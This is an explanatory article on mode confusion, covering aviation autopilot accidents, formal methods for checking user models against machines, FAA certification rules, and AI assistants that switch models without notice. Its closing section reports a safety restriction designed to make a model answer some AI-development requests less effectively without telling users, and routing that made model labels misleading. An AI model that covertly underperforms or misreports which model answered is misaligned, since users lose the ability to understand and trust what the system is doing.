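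Another pass separates no more pairs. The remaining pairs are 1 and 2, and 4 and 5, so the smallest adequate display has four modes: a climb that will stop, levelling off, a climb without a limit, and holding.

Merging states 1 and 2 is safe because a pilot who does not know which is active can still predict, after any sequence of events, whether the aircraft will level off. If the pilot needed to know the climbing mode for another reason, such as managing the airspeed, the designers would put the two states in different groups at the start and the algorithm would never merge them.

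Merging states 1 and 3 creates an error state. Imagine a display that shows "capture active" for both, and a pilot who has learned that "capture active" means the aircraft will stop at its target whichever climbing mode is selected:

| Event | Machine | User model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | State 1, climbing | Capture active |
| Aircraft nears target | State 3, levelling off | Capture active |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | State 4, climbing without a limit | Capture active |
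| Aircraft reaches target | State 4, still climbing | Holding altitude |

The algorithm can also show how a change to the machine would affect what the pilot must learn. If the designers keep the capture in force during the level-off, as Leveson and Palmer proposed, selecting vertical speed in state 3 leads to state 1 and selecting airspeed leads to state 2. Nothing then distinguishes state 3 from states 1 and 2, so all three can share a name and the pilot has three modes to learn instead of four.

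An interface is adequate in Degani and Heymann's sense if a user who notices every change and forgets nothing can always predict what the machine will do. The original MD-88 display passes this test because its two windows together distinguished all four modes, but the captain had only a tenth of a second to read them.

### Large machines and unpredictable ones

Six states give few pairs to compare, but real systems have many more states because each setting multiplies the number. Twenty independent on/off settings produce about a million states and about 550 billion pairs. Faster procedures can handle machines of that size by splitting whole groups of states instead of comparing pairs, but even these soon become impractical if the description includes exact sensor readings. Designers usually simplify the description first, so the result depends on whether the simplification was right.

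The smallest user model may also not be unique. Suppose an event cannot happen in state A, sets off a warning in state B and does nothing in state C. State A can share a name with B or with C, but B and C cannot share one. Both groupings are equally small, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing between them, though people might find one much easier to understand.

Bredereke and Lankenau point out a more serious restriction in Degani and Heymann's approach, which assumes a deterministic machine, in which the same event in the same state always has the same result. Software is usually deterministic if one can see all of it, but it can look random to an operator when the result depends on something the displays leave out.

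The original Boeing 737 MAX had a fault of this kind. On the previous generation of the 737, pulling back on the control column stopped the electric motor from trimming the nose down, whether the command came from the autopilot, another automatic system or the pilot's own switch. The MAX added software called MCAS, which trimmed the nose down in certain conditions during manual flight. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cut-out whenever MCAS was trimming the nose down. Nothing in the cockpit showed which system was moving the tailplane, so a pilot had no way to tell whether pulling back would stop it. The pilots failed to overcome MCAS in two fatal accidents, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019.

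To write a correct user model from the pilot's point of view, an analyst would have to state that pulling back may or may not stop the motor. Whether that model is adequate depends on how strictly the check compares it with the machine.

### Mode confusion as a failed refinement

Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau, computer scientists at the University of Bremen, proposed a looser comparison. They noticed that researchers who used computers to search for mode confusion had seldom defined it precisely, so they based a definition on refinement, the mathematical relation between a specification and a correct implementation. They treat the user model as a specification that the machine, as the user perceives it, has to implement.

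Their notation is Communicating Sequential Processes, or CSP, which Tony Hoare devised for describing systems by the events an outsider can observe. A trace is a sequence of events that a system can perform. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse after it. If S is the user model and P the perceived machine, P refines S when

traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

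The part about traces means the machine never does anything the user model rules out, and the part about failures means it never refuses something the user model guarantees. In Bredereke and Lankenau's example, a user who dials a number on a telephone expects either an alert tone or a busy tone. If the telephone starts ringing instead, it has produced a trace that is not in the user model. If it stays silent, it has refused both tones, but the user model allows it to refuse only one.

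The machine's behavior must fit the user's model, but the two need not match exactly. The user does not know in advance which tone will sound but is aware of this, so neither tone is a surprise. Degani and Heymann, like most others who have used model checkers on the problem, require an exact match. Bredereke and Lankenau consider this stronger than necessary and suspect that it is partly due to the tools, since only one model checker at the time, FDR, could test for this kind of refinement.

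*A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) also simplifies the machine and the user's model of it before comparing them, keeping only what matters for safety. For example, a wheelchair approaching an obstacle at 81.5 centimetres per second and one approaching at 82 are both "fast". A mode is a set of possible future behaviours in the simplified description, and two states belong to different modes only if the system may later behave differently in some way that affects safety. Mode confusion occurs if the simplified machine, as perceived, is not a refinement of the simplified user model. An automation surprise is the same failure between the full versions.

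This definition gives "mode" a broader meaning than it has in a cockpit manual. The driver in the adaptive cruise control example, who has forgotten the set speed, would be in a mode confusion if the difference in speed affects safety, because a car set to a high speed will later behave differently from one set to a low speed. A design and a user model count as confusing if any possible sequence of events would make the system behave differently from what the model predicts, even if no such sequence has ever occurred.

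The looser test has a weakness, because a user who expects anything at all can never be surprised. Every machine refines a user model that allows every event and guarantees none. On the 737 MAX, for example, a pilot who had learned on the earlier 737 that pulling back on the column always stops the motor would fail the test, but one who had learned that it may or may not would pass, and would still not know whether to rely on it. Bredereke and Lankenau recognise a version of this problem. They say that users may lose track if they have to follow several possible outcomes at once, and they propose changing the requirements so that the machine signals which choice it has made. They also agree that the *smallest* safe user model should match the machine exactly, but they treat that as a separate question from whether a user model is correct.

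Degani and Heymann's starting groups specify what the operator must be able to tell apart, which refinement does not. Later research on generating user models automatically takes a position between exact matching and refinement by treating commands and observations differently. At every point the user model must contain exactly the commands that the machine will accept, but it may allow for more observations than the machine will produce. This suits an operator's job, because not knowing whether a button works is usually worse than being unsure which of two messages will appear.

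### Where the two models come apart

Bredereke and Lankenau distinguish three interfaces at which information can change on its way to the software or the user: between the environment and the machine or user, between the software and its sensors and actuators, and between the user's senses and mind. The software and the user receive information about the same environment through different, imperfect channels, so the software's data can differ from the user's beliefs even if the program is correct and the user understands it. Near Schiphol, for example, the aircraft was at 2,000 feet while the autothrottle's software was receiving a height of minus 8 feet.

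Their classification of mode confusion follows from asking which part of the comparison failed. The 2002 version had three causes, and the 2004 version added incorrect processing. The cases in this table come from the accidents and incidents described earlier, not from Bredereke and Lankenau:

| Cause | What goes wrong | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect knowledge | The user's model of the machine or its environment is wrong | The San Francisco trainee expected the autothrottle to wake up from HOLD |
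| Incorrect abstraction | The user knows the machine but leaves out something that matters for safety | A pilot who knows about the MD-88's capture mode but dismisses it as a detail of the level-off |
| Incorrect observation | The user's senses or attention miss an event | The Royal Majesty's officers did not notice "DR" on the receiver |
| Incorrect processing | The user's model is right, but the user forgets where it stands or misapplies it | The San Francisco trainee apparently forgot that he had set 3,000 feet |

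The definitions also distinguish most of these causes. If the comparison fails but would succeed for a user with perfect senses, the cause is observation. If it would fail even with perfect senses, the cause is the user's knowledge. If the full models agree and only the simplified ones disagree, the user has simplified wrongly. Comparing models does not reveal incorrect processing, because the user's model is correct and the fault lies in how they use it.

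Leveson's six features describe the design, whereas these causes describe how the user came to be wrong. Every cause in the table is somebody's mistaken belief, oversight or lapse, but this does not necessarily put the blame on the operator, because the analyst finds the mistake by comparing two documents and can ask whether anybody could have avoided it. For example, nobody can see behind their own head, however diligent they are. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, improving a user's knowledge of such limits helps little, because an event that the user knows may occur but cannot perceive is one more unpredictable choice to keep track of.

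### The Bremen wheelchair

Bredereke and Lankenau tried the method on Rolland, a commercial electric wheelchair that researchers in Bremen had fitted with a computer, a ring of sonar sensors and a laser range finder. The passenger steers with a joystick. The software brakes if a collision is imminent, and an obstacle avoidance function steers around objects in the way. If the joystick points to one side of an obstacle, the wheelchair passes on that side. If it points straight at the obstacle, the software treats this as a request to approach it.

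Avoidance begins without a command, so it is an indirect mode change. The designers expected that a passenger who had not noticed the change would keep the joystick in the same position at the end of the detour and find the wheelchair heading the wrong way. They therefore added a "steer-back" phase, in which the software interprets an unchanged joystick position relative to the wheelchair's direction of travel before the detour. This lets a passenger cross a corridor full of people just by pointing the joystick forward. However, the same joystick position has a different effect in this phase, which would count as an ambiguous interface on Leveson's list.

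For the user model, Bredereke interviewed Lankenau, who had driven the wheelchair extensively. Lankenau had seen its source code but did not think about it while driving, and his model had only four parts: halted, driving under the user's control, avoiding an obstacle and steering back. The wheelchair had no requirements document, so the two reconstructed its requirements from the source code. They wrote down the user model first so that the code would not influence it.

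The full descriptions were far too large to compare automatically. In the simplified ones, speeds from 42 centimetres per second backwards to 84 forwards became "standstill", "slow" and "fast", and of all the obstacles nearby only the closest one on the wheelchair's path remained. Even so, the comparison involved about 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions. It turned up these problems:

- **Obstacles behind the passenger.** In a curve, the back of the wheelchair swings outwards and may come close to something the passenger cannot see. The software reacts, and the wheelchair seems to brake or turn for no reason. Bredereke and Lankenau noticed this while writing down what the senses can do, before running any search, and the search found it again.
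- **Senses of different speeds.** A passenger feels the joystick move at once but feels the wheelchair accelerate only later, and can give another command in between. At 6 kilometres an hour this hardly matters.
- **Steering at a standstill.** Lankenau believed that the steering returned to straight whenever the wheelchair stopped. In fact the passenger can turn the wheels while stationary, and may have to do so to get past an obstacle close in front, because a turn begun while moving is wider.

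The researchers had not known about the problems with the speeds of the senses and with steering at a standstill, although Lankenau knew even the wheelchair's more obscure properties. This is good evidence that the method can find things an expert overlooks. Their solutions for the analysis are less reassuring. They corrected Lankenau's model of the steering, added the limits of his vision to his model of his own senses, and assumed that the wheelchair was slow enough for delays in perception not to matter. They also proposed a light to show when the wheelchair was avoiding an obstacle or steering back, and later wrote that the display should have shown which part of the wheelchair was about to collide.

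After these corrections, FDR found no further mode confusion. The proof covers every sequence of events in the simplified models, but only for this user and while his beliefs stay the same. He was a robotics researcher, and the wheelchair was for disabled and elderly people. Bredereke and Lankenau acknowledge that an expert's model cannot reveal problems specific to novices. They wanted to show that the method was feasible on a problem of practical size, not to find the best way of eliciting what users believe. An up-to-date requirements document with a separate section on safety might have revealed the steering error sooner, and they recommend one to other designers.

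### From adequate to learnable

The smallest possible user model can still be hard to learn. The algorithm minimises the number of states, regardless of whether people find the groupings natural or arbitrary. In the altitude example, the merged modes happen to have sensible meanings, such as "a climb that will stop", but the procedure doesn't guarantee this. It could merge two states that respond alike but look unrelated to an operator, and operators would then have to learn a mode with no obvious purpose. Lankenau's model of the wheelchair was organised around what he was trying to do, so its structure differed from the software's.

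Bredereke and Lankenau write that training material must be learnable as well as complete, and that complexity is an important obstacle to learning. Designers could add a few redundant modes if these made the whole easier to remember, and the generated model would then be the minimum. An operator who knows less than that will eventually be unable to predict what the machine will do. According to psychological studies that Bredereke and Lankenau cite, even an operator who knows the whole model uses a smaller working version for the task at hand, and that version can omit something the training covered.

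In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013) observe that failures in complex systems are hard to anticipate because people and automation interact in unexpected ways, which is the reason for having a computer search the combinations. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, explain why the human part of such a search is less developed. Engineers can model the machine because they are designing it, and they can model the environment from their knowledge of the field. A model of a person has to account for psychological, neurological and social influences that are hard to formalize. Some of the conditions that affect performance most, such as workload, trust and boredom, cannot be measured directly.

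Degani and Heymann's approach avoids much of this difficulty because it calculates what the operator must know from the machine. It needs no theory of boredom to show that a pilot who cannot tell state 1 from state 3 will eventually be wrong. For the same reason, it can reject a display but cannot establish that people will cope with one that passes. To find that out, researchers would have to teach operators the generated model and test them some months later. Comparing them with operators who had learned from the ordinary manual would also show whether the smallest model is easier to remember than the one manufacturers now teach.

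## From findings to design rules and certification

After an incident or a computer search reveals a confusing mode, a manufacturer can redesign the automation, improve the displays, or give crews a new procedure or better training. Changing procedures or training is cheaper and much faster than changing the aircraft. In *Analysis of Complexity Evolution Management and Human Performance Issues in Commercial Aircraft*, Vakil and Hansman (2000) compared these remedies and concluded that manufacturers would eventually have to change how they design automation.

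The right remedy depends on why the crew misread the system. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro argues that no single remedy can correct both a poor mental model and missing information about the automation's current state.

### Procedures that work around a fault

Vakil and Hansman describe a procedure that required pilots of some MD-80s, the family that includes the MD-88, to re-arm altitude capture every time they changed the climb rate. The fault it was meant to address appears to be the one behind Palmer's altitude bust.

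This procedure works even if the pilot has not noticed that the autopilot has entered its capture mode, so it suits a change that nobody could see in time. But pilots have to take the extra step on every such climb to guard against a rare coincidence. The procedure is also safe only if the control they use can never cancel a capture. In Rushby's model, one button does both jobs, so pressing it while the capture was still armed would switch the capture off.

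Other procedures are hardest to follow when crews most need them. On 20 December 1995, a Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, when a controller cleared it to the Rozo navigation point. According to Vakil and Hansman, the pilots probably entered "R" and chose the first name on the list, which was for a point near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards it, and by the time the crew turned back they were too low and too far off course to avoid a mountain.

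After the Cali crash, a bulletin told 757 and 767 pilots to check the latitude and longitude of any point that shared its name with another. It also said this might be impractical during an approach, which the Cali crew had been flying. In that case, pilots were to tune the radio beacon by hand and identify it by its sound.

Some airlines have gone further and told pilots not to use large parts of the automation. This reduces what pilots have to learn, but the automation may still enter a prohibited mode by itself.

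### Training built from the software

Manuals are an unreliable basis for training if they leave out rare behaviour. *Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes a web-based trainer built from a model of the autopilot's actual software. Pilots carry out air traffic control instructions on a copy of the control panel and main display, and the program corrects them immediately. Labels beside each control show what it would do at that moment, and the program gradually removes them as the pilot learns.

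The labels are needed because the cockpit does not provide the same information. On the autopilot that Sherry and colleagues modelled, the annunciator could show the same words whether the aircraft was going to stop at its assigned altitude or fly away from it. They planned to compare pilots trained with the tutor against pilots trained from ordinary manuals, but reported no results. The tutor's rules are accurate, but it is unknown whether pilots remember them.

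Industry experts have tended to rank training above displays. Joshi and colleagues cite a team that studied loss-of-control accidents and recommended 536 interventions. The team ranked better training on automated flight systems sixth in importance and better feedback from the automation twenty-second. These rankings were the experts' judgement about a broad class of accidents, and they had not tested either remedy.

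In 1998, Feary and colleagues published a NASA simulator experiment that tested both training and display design. One group of airline pilots flew with their usual knowledge, a second was first trained in the logic of vertical guidance, and a third had the same training plus a new annunciator that described what the aircraft was doing instead of naming control modes. Trained pilots performed better than untrained ones, and those with the new annunciator performed best. No group had the new annunciator without the training, so the experiment could not show whether a better display can replace training.

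### Displays that show what will happen next

Vakil and Hansman tested a more ambitious display. It resembles the moving map that pilots already use, but gives a side view of the flight. A line shows the aircraft's predicted climb or descent, and the display marks where the automation is expected to change mode. It also shows the next mode, its targets and whether the throttles or the elevators will control speed.

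Airline pilots watched a researcher fly scenarios in a simulator and pressed a button whenever they noticed an uncommanded mode change, a programming error or an unsafe operation. They understood the problems better with the display, and the difference was statistically significant at the 90 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 95. The display helped most when pilots could use it to foresee a problem. For example, they realised sooner that the aircraft would miss an altitude restriction. It helped less when another instrument gave the same information.

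The experiment probably overstates the benefit in service. The pilots were volunteers who may have been inclined to like new technology, they knew they were looking for mode problems, and they did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time. They also placed little value on the indication of whether throttles or elevators were controlling the speed. At San Francisco neither was controlling it, which suggests that pilots' preferences are a poor guide to the information they will need in rare cases.

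Making a mode name more prominent does not help if the name is ambiguous. Feary and Roth, in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that "RETARD" on the displays of flight 1951 stood for two autothrottle behaviours. The crew would have expected to see it for the behaviour that was not active, so the word would have seemed right to them even in a brighter box.

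Mumaw, who described Boeing's eye-tracking experiment in 2000, has since proposed an "interpreter display" that would explain the automation's behaviour to the crew without changing the underlying modes. This is attractive for aircraft already in service. The display still needs a trial against ordinary annunciators, preferably in the unusual situations where annunciators mislead crews.

### Removing the surprise

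Changing the automation is the only remedy that does not depend on the crew noticing or remembering something, and it can be done without removing a useful function. Vakil and Hansman used simulators to test what happens when a pilot in a descending aircraft turns the altitude knob past the aircraft's current altitude and keeps turning. On the Boeing 737-500, the engines began to speed up at once, before the pilot had settled on an altitude. On the 757/767, the 777 and the Airbus A320, the automation continued the descent until the number stopped changing and then added power to climb, so the pilot could finish choosing an altitude first.

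A redesign can introduce new surprises, as Leveson and Palmer's repair of the altitude capture did. It is also expensive, and Vakil and Hansman expected manufacturers to alter displays on existing aircraft only in extreme cases, such as the A320's vertical speed window after the Strasbourg crash. They thought better mode logic would have to wait for new aircraft.

### Writing the operator's model first

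For those new aircraft, Vakil and Hansman proposed reversing the usual order, in which manufacturers specify and build the software and then write training material to describe it. In their Operator Directed Process, designers first work out what the automation has to do and write a model of it that pilots can use. The model must explain every behaviour that matters in operation, including in emergencies. The designers derive the training material and procedures from it, and then the software specification.

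Engineers will sometimes be unable to build what the model describes. They must then change the model and check how the change affects training before they revise the software. That way, they find out that an awkward exception adds to the training while it is still easy to remove. If the result is too complicated for pilots, the designers may have to give up a function.

The process would also change certification. Regulators would still check the software against its specification, but they would also compare the finished system with the pilots' model and training material, which could expose a requirements failure. Vakil and Hansman relied mainly on trials with people to make this comparison. A refinement check like the one on the Bremen wheelchair could do part of it by computer, using the designers' written model instead of one reconstructed from an interview.

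The evidence for the process is thin. Vakil and Hansman tried it on one small software project, whose users accepted the product quickly, needed little training and were satisfied. They had no similar project using a conventional process to compare it with. The trial also departed from the plan. The team left the documentation until the final stages, and they found the operator's model insufficient as a software specification. They had to add a more detailed model for the designers, but kept the idea of writing the operator's model early.

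Designers also need a way to tell when a model is becoming too complicated. Vakil and Hansman borrowed cyclomatic complexity, a measure that programmers use to count the independent paths through a piece of code. If an analyst draws a mode change as boxes joined by arrows, with one start and one end, the number of paths is

paths = arrows − boxes + 2.

If the autopilot changes mode when one condition holds and otherwise stays as it is, the diagram has four boxes (the test, the change, no change and the end) and four arrows, which gives 4 − 4 + 2 = 2 paths. If two conditions must both hold, the diagram has five boxes and six arrows, which gives 6 − 5 + 2 = 3 paths. Each further yes-or-no condition normally adds another path.

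To see whether the count matches what pilots find difficult, Vakil and Hansman asked pilots in a web survey to name complicated mode changes. They compared 29 of these with 33 typical changes, and the ones pilots had named tended to have more paths. In direct comparisons, pilots also rated changes with more paths as more complicated. Vakil and Hansman did not consider the survey conclusive and suggested using the count to flag suspicious changes.

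Relying on the number alone would be a mistake, because it reflects the conditions in the logic but not whether pilots can see them or have time to react. In Palmer's altitude bust, the effect of turning the wheel depended only on whether the autopilot had begun to level off. That gives two paths, the lowest score any conditional change can have.

### The rules in force

Two sections of the US airworthiness standards for large airliners deal with mode confusion, and the European standards have sections with the same numbers. Section 25.1329 covers flight guidance systems, which include the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle. The FAA amended it in 2006, and the U.S. Department of Transportation said the change eliminated significant differences from the European rule. The amended rule applies to new designs and significant changes to existing ones, so many older aircraft never had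 to meet it.

The US federal regulation *Flight guidance system*, in the eCFR text in force in June 2026, requires controls, displays and alerts that "minimize flightcrew errors and confusion" about how the system behaves. The crew must be able to see the current mode, any armed modes, mode transitions, and reversions (automatic changes to another mode). The position of a switch does not count as an indication. The system must not create a potential hazard when a pilot overrides the autopilot or autothrottle by force.

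Section 25.1302, which the FAA added in 2013, covers all the equipment that pilots use from their seats to fly the aircraft. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously wherever its behaviour affects their work, and pilots must be able to intervene appropriately. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help crews manage errors that manufacturers can reasonably expect in service. This last requirement excludes reckless and malicious acts, errors under duress and lapses of manual flying skill.

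This is close to the argument that confusion among trained operators is a fault in the requirements. In its guidance on the section, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the FAA acknowledges that even well-trained, alert crews make errors and that design influences some of them. But manufacturers may assume that crews have been trained on the equipment, so a lot depends on how much they expect that training to achieve.

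More detailed advice is in the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014). Regulators do not use Leveson's six categories, but the rules and guidance address all of them to some degree:

| Design feature | What the rules or guidance call for |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | Plainly marked controls, with a warning that pilots make mistakes when one control sets several targets |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Predictable and unambiguous equipment |
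| Indirect mode change | A clear announcement of every change that matters to the crew |
| Operator authority limit | No hazard when a pilot overrides the automation by force |
| Unintended side effect | Enough information for the crew to work out the consequences of their actions |
| Lack of feedback | Active and armed modes on display, in different places and colours |

None of this bans indirect mode changes. The FAA gives altitude capture as an example of a mode that the display should announce, because a pilot's actions may have different effects in that mode, as they did in Palmer's case.

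When a mode changes from armed to active, the FAA suggests drawing a box around its name or flashing the name for about ten seconds. The A320 that crashed near Strasbourg already had a ten-second box, and Boeing's researchers found that pilots missed many changes marked in a similar way. The FAA itself warns that announcing a mode may not be enough when the crew are busy, so it asks manufacturers to consider what would happen if the crew missed the change and to add an alert if necessary. This matters more than the advice about boxes because it allows for pilots sometimes not looking.

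The guidance on overriding an autopilot reflects the lessons of Nagoya. A light bump should not disconnect the autopilot. For some aircraft, the FAA mentions 25 pounds (about 11 kilograms) as a significant force outside approaches, and accepts higher thresholds near the ground. A sustained push below the threshold should not create a hazard either, so the automatic trim should not oppose the pilot's input and leave the aircraft dangerously out of balance.

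Manufacturers may still build an autopilot that never disconnects when a pilot overrides it, provided this is not hazardous. The FAA allows them to reduce the hazard with an alert and a crew procedure. The procedure is the weaker of the two, since the A300's manual already contained a caution before the Nagoya crash.

### What an applicant has to show

Applicants start by agreeing on a certification plan with the FAA. For section 25.1302, they list each system, the tasks that crews perform with it and the rules that apply, then propose how to show compliance with each. The FAA expects more rigorous evidence for features that are new, complex (such as a knob with several control modes) or closely linked to other systems. It also encourages manufacturers to raise human factors questions early, which addresses Vakil and Hansman's complaint that regulators used to evaluate cockpits in flight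 tests, when changes were expensive.

The evidence for flight guidance systems may combine analysis, laboratory tests, simulation and test flights. Some tests make explicit assumptions about pilots. For example, when a test pilot demonstrates recovery from an autopilot failure, the FAA expects the pilot to wait between recognising the failure and acting, for three seconds in cruise and one second on an approach. These delays make the tests more realistic, but they begin only when the pilot recognises that something is wrong, so they do not represent a crew who see a plausible mode name and suspect nothing.

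The FAA does not require a formal search for mode confusion. Its guidance is not mandatory, so a manufacturer could propose such a search as part of its analysis. Formal methods are better established in software certification, where an industry supplement published in 2011 explains how applicants can use them to verify a program. This verification usually means proving that the program meets its requirements, not searching them for mode confusion. Feary and Roth found few existing methods suitable for evaluating people and automation together early in the design of safety-critical systems.

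In December 2020, after the two 737 MAX accidents, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA details of the autopilot, the autothrottle, and any system that changes the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. Safety assessments of significant design changes must also use realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. The disclosure requirement would have covered MCAS and many indirect mode changes. Disclosure gives regulators a list of systems to examine, but does not in itself show that crews will understand them.

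The Act did not lead to a new version of the flight guidance rule. In June 2026 the eCFR still gave April 2006 as the date of the latest amendment to section 25.1329.

There is also no known published case of a formal analysis of mode confusion changing a certified product. The flight guidance and descent studies used hypothetical designs, and Airbus had already offered its revised A320 speed protection when Crow and colleagues modelled it. However, manufacturers may have used such methods privately and corrected a design before anyone outside the company saw it.

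## AI assistants that switch model or mode unannounced

A new airliner's displays must show the crew when the aircraft changes mode. AI companies have taken longer to decide what their assistants should show, and in 2025 and 2026 some added notices only after users complained.

### The modes of an AI assistant

An assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. A company usually offers several language models, which differ in speed, cost and ability. The choice of model is a mode in the strict sense, because the same question can produce a different answer depending on which model receives it. The reasoning level, which controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, is another mode. In AI agents, which can change files or run commands, a permission mode sets which actions the agent may take without asking.

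A single setting can change both the model and the available features. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), from October 2026 chats on most paid plans run on GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning levels from Instant to Extra High. The Pro option uses a different model, GPT-6 Astra, and does not support the interactive charts and calculators that the other levels can add to an answer. A user who chooses Pro to get more reasoning therefore also changes the model and loses a feature. OpenAI documents both effects, but users could not infer them from the setting's name.

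### The GPT-5 router

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users chose from a list of models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the list a "very confusing mess", according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). GPT-5 replaced the list with a router, a program that chooses a model for each request. OpenAI told users in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that they no longer needed to pick the "right" model.

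OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and what the user asks for. For example, writing "think hard about this" could lead the router to choose the reasoning model. After users reached their usage limit, smaller versions of the models answered their questions.

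The router chose the mode for users, which kept them from choosing the wrong one, so Altman had a point. But the modes still existed, and the router's rules were harder to learn than an autopilot's. Engineers can write the conditions for altitude capture in a table, but OpenAI trained the router continuously on data that included how often users switched models, so even an accurate description of its behaviour could soon be out of date.

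Many users disliked losing control, and some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied routing, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, but he could not confirm it. If a specialist had to guess what the system was doing, ordinary users had little chance of working out why an answer was poor.

OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing, and it brought back an older model, GPT-4o, for paying users. It also added manual Fast and Thinking settings alongside the automatic one, and users could hover over the Regenerate button to see which model had answered, according to the technology news site The Decoder. That label helps users who already suspect a switch, but others can easily miss it.

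In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. They got the fast model GPT-5.2 Instant by default, and their hard questions no longer went to a stronger model automatically. OpenAI said the change gave users more control, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argued that OpenAI should have taught people when to use slower models instead. Users still have to know that the fast default may be the wrong mode for their question.

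### Sensitive messages sent to another model

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing, for safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system might send a message to a reasoning model or to GPT-5. OpenAI considered these models better suited to such topics. Each switch lasted for one message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

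OpenAI had a serious reason for the switch. Many people became attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and after an update in spring 2025 the model affirmed some users' destructive feelings, including thoughts of suicide, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October update to its default model, and that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. If those figures are right, they are a good reason to have the improved model answer a person in distress, but not to hide the change.

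Users received no notice at first, and the routing was broader than they might have expected. OpenAI had presented it as a response to "acute distress", whereas Turley's statement covered any sensitive or emotional topic. A user writing as lex-au tested which prompts triggered it and published the results in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. The selected model answered a plain request to distil the last reply, but a version worded as if to a companion triggered the switch. lex-au concluded that the cause was the personal tone rather than the task. These are one person's tests, but they suggest that the rule was hard to predict.

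TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a user who complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". The menu had become an unreliable display for anyone who had selected GPT-4o, because it showed the model they had chosen, which was not necessarily the model that answered.

Telling users which model is active only when they ask is weak feedback, because people ask only if they already suspect something. The answers were also unreliable. By October some replies carried a note that GPT-5 had answered and that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to models that take extra care. In the discussion Diana (2025) started, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a forum member quoted OpenAI's help article as saying that a model can be wrong about its own identity and that users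 should trust the note. So a user who had followed Turley's advice and asked ChatGPT could have received a wrong answer. OpenAI nevertheless repeated in October that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*.

Another participant in Diana's discussion reported that the note appeared on a computer only when the user hovered over a small icon, and not at all in the mobile app. The user who posted *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* on the forum saw the note but could not tell whether OpenAI had switched the model or mislabelled the reply.

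Diana noticed that GPT-4o's fiction had become flatter. She scored samples from before the change at 14 out of 14 and samples from after it at 4, and reported that the model had got worse. Others in the discussion thought GPT-5 was writing the replies. Nobody established who was right. A reliable label on every reply would have let her rule out one of the two explanations.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 models from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). That ended this substitution, but OpenAI may still route sensitive messages to another model. As of October 2026, the model used in an ordinary chat depends on the user's plan and chosen reasoning level.

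### Falling back to a weaker model

Some products released in 2026 use classifiers to detect dangerous requests and pass flagged ones to a less capable model. This is an indirect mode change, and it can affect users whose legitimate work resembles an attack. The companies now say they tell the user when this happens, but two of the systems did not do so consistently at launch.

Starting with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, rerouted requests to the older GPT-5.2 when its filters detected suspicious cybersecurity activity. When OpenAI wrote *Cyber Safety*, only a test version of the command-line program displayed a notice, and other versions were to follow within days. The company acknowledged that the filters sometimes flagged legitimate work. In the forum discussion *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user complained that false alarms were locking people out of the model. By April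 2026 the command-line program was showing people when it had rerouted them, according to the practitioner's guide *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026).

For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced the automatic switch with a delay. Users see a message that the request needs additional safety checks, and may be offered a faster, less capable model. Switching is optional, and OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". This removes the indirect mode change, but the message can still mislead because it refers to "this request", whereas the checks may run on every request from an account whose recent activity the filters considered risky. A user who asks a harmless question may look for a problem in its wording when the cause is something they did last week.

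Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with visible restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, but deliberately hid its restriction on building advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's original text, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable would keep answering such requests, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or slightly retraining part of it. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

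In most of the cases described earlier, designers left out a display because they did not foresee that anyone would need it. Anthropic instead required that there be no display. The company later explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. It said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release the model sooner with few false alarms. Willison (2026) reproduces this explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*.

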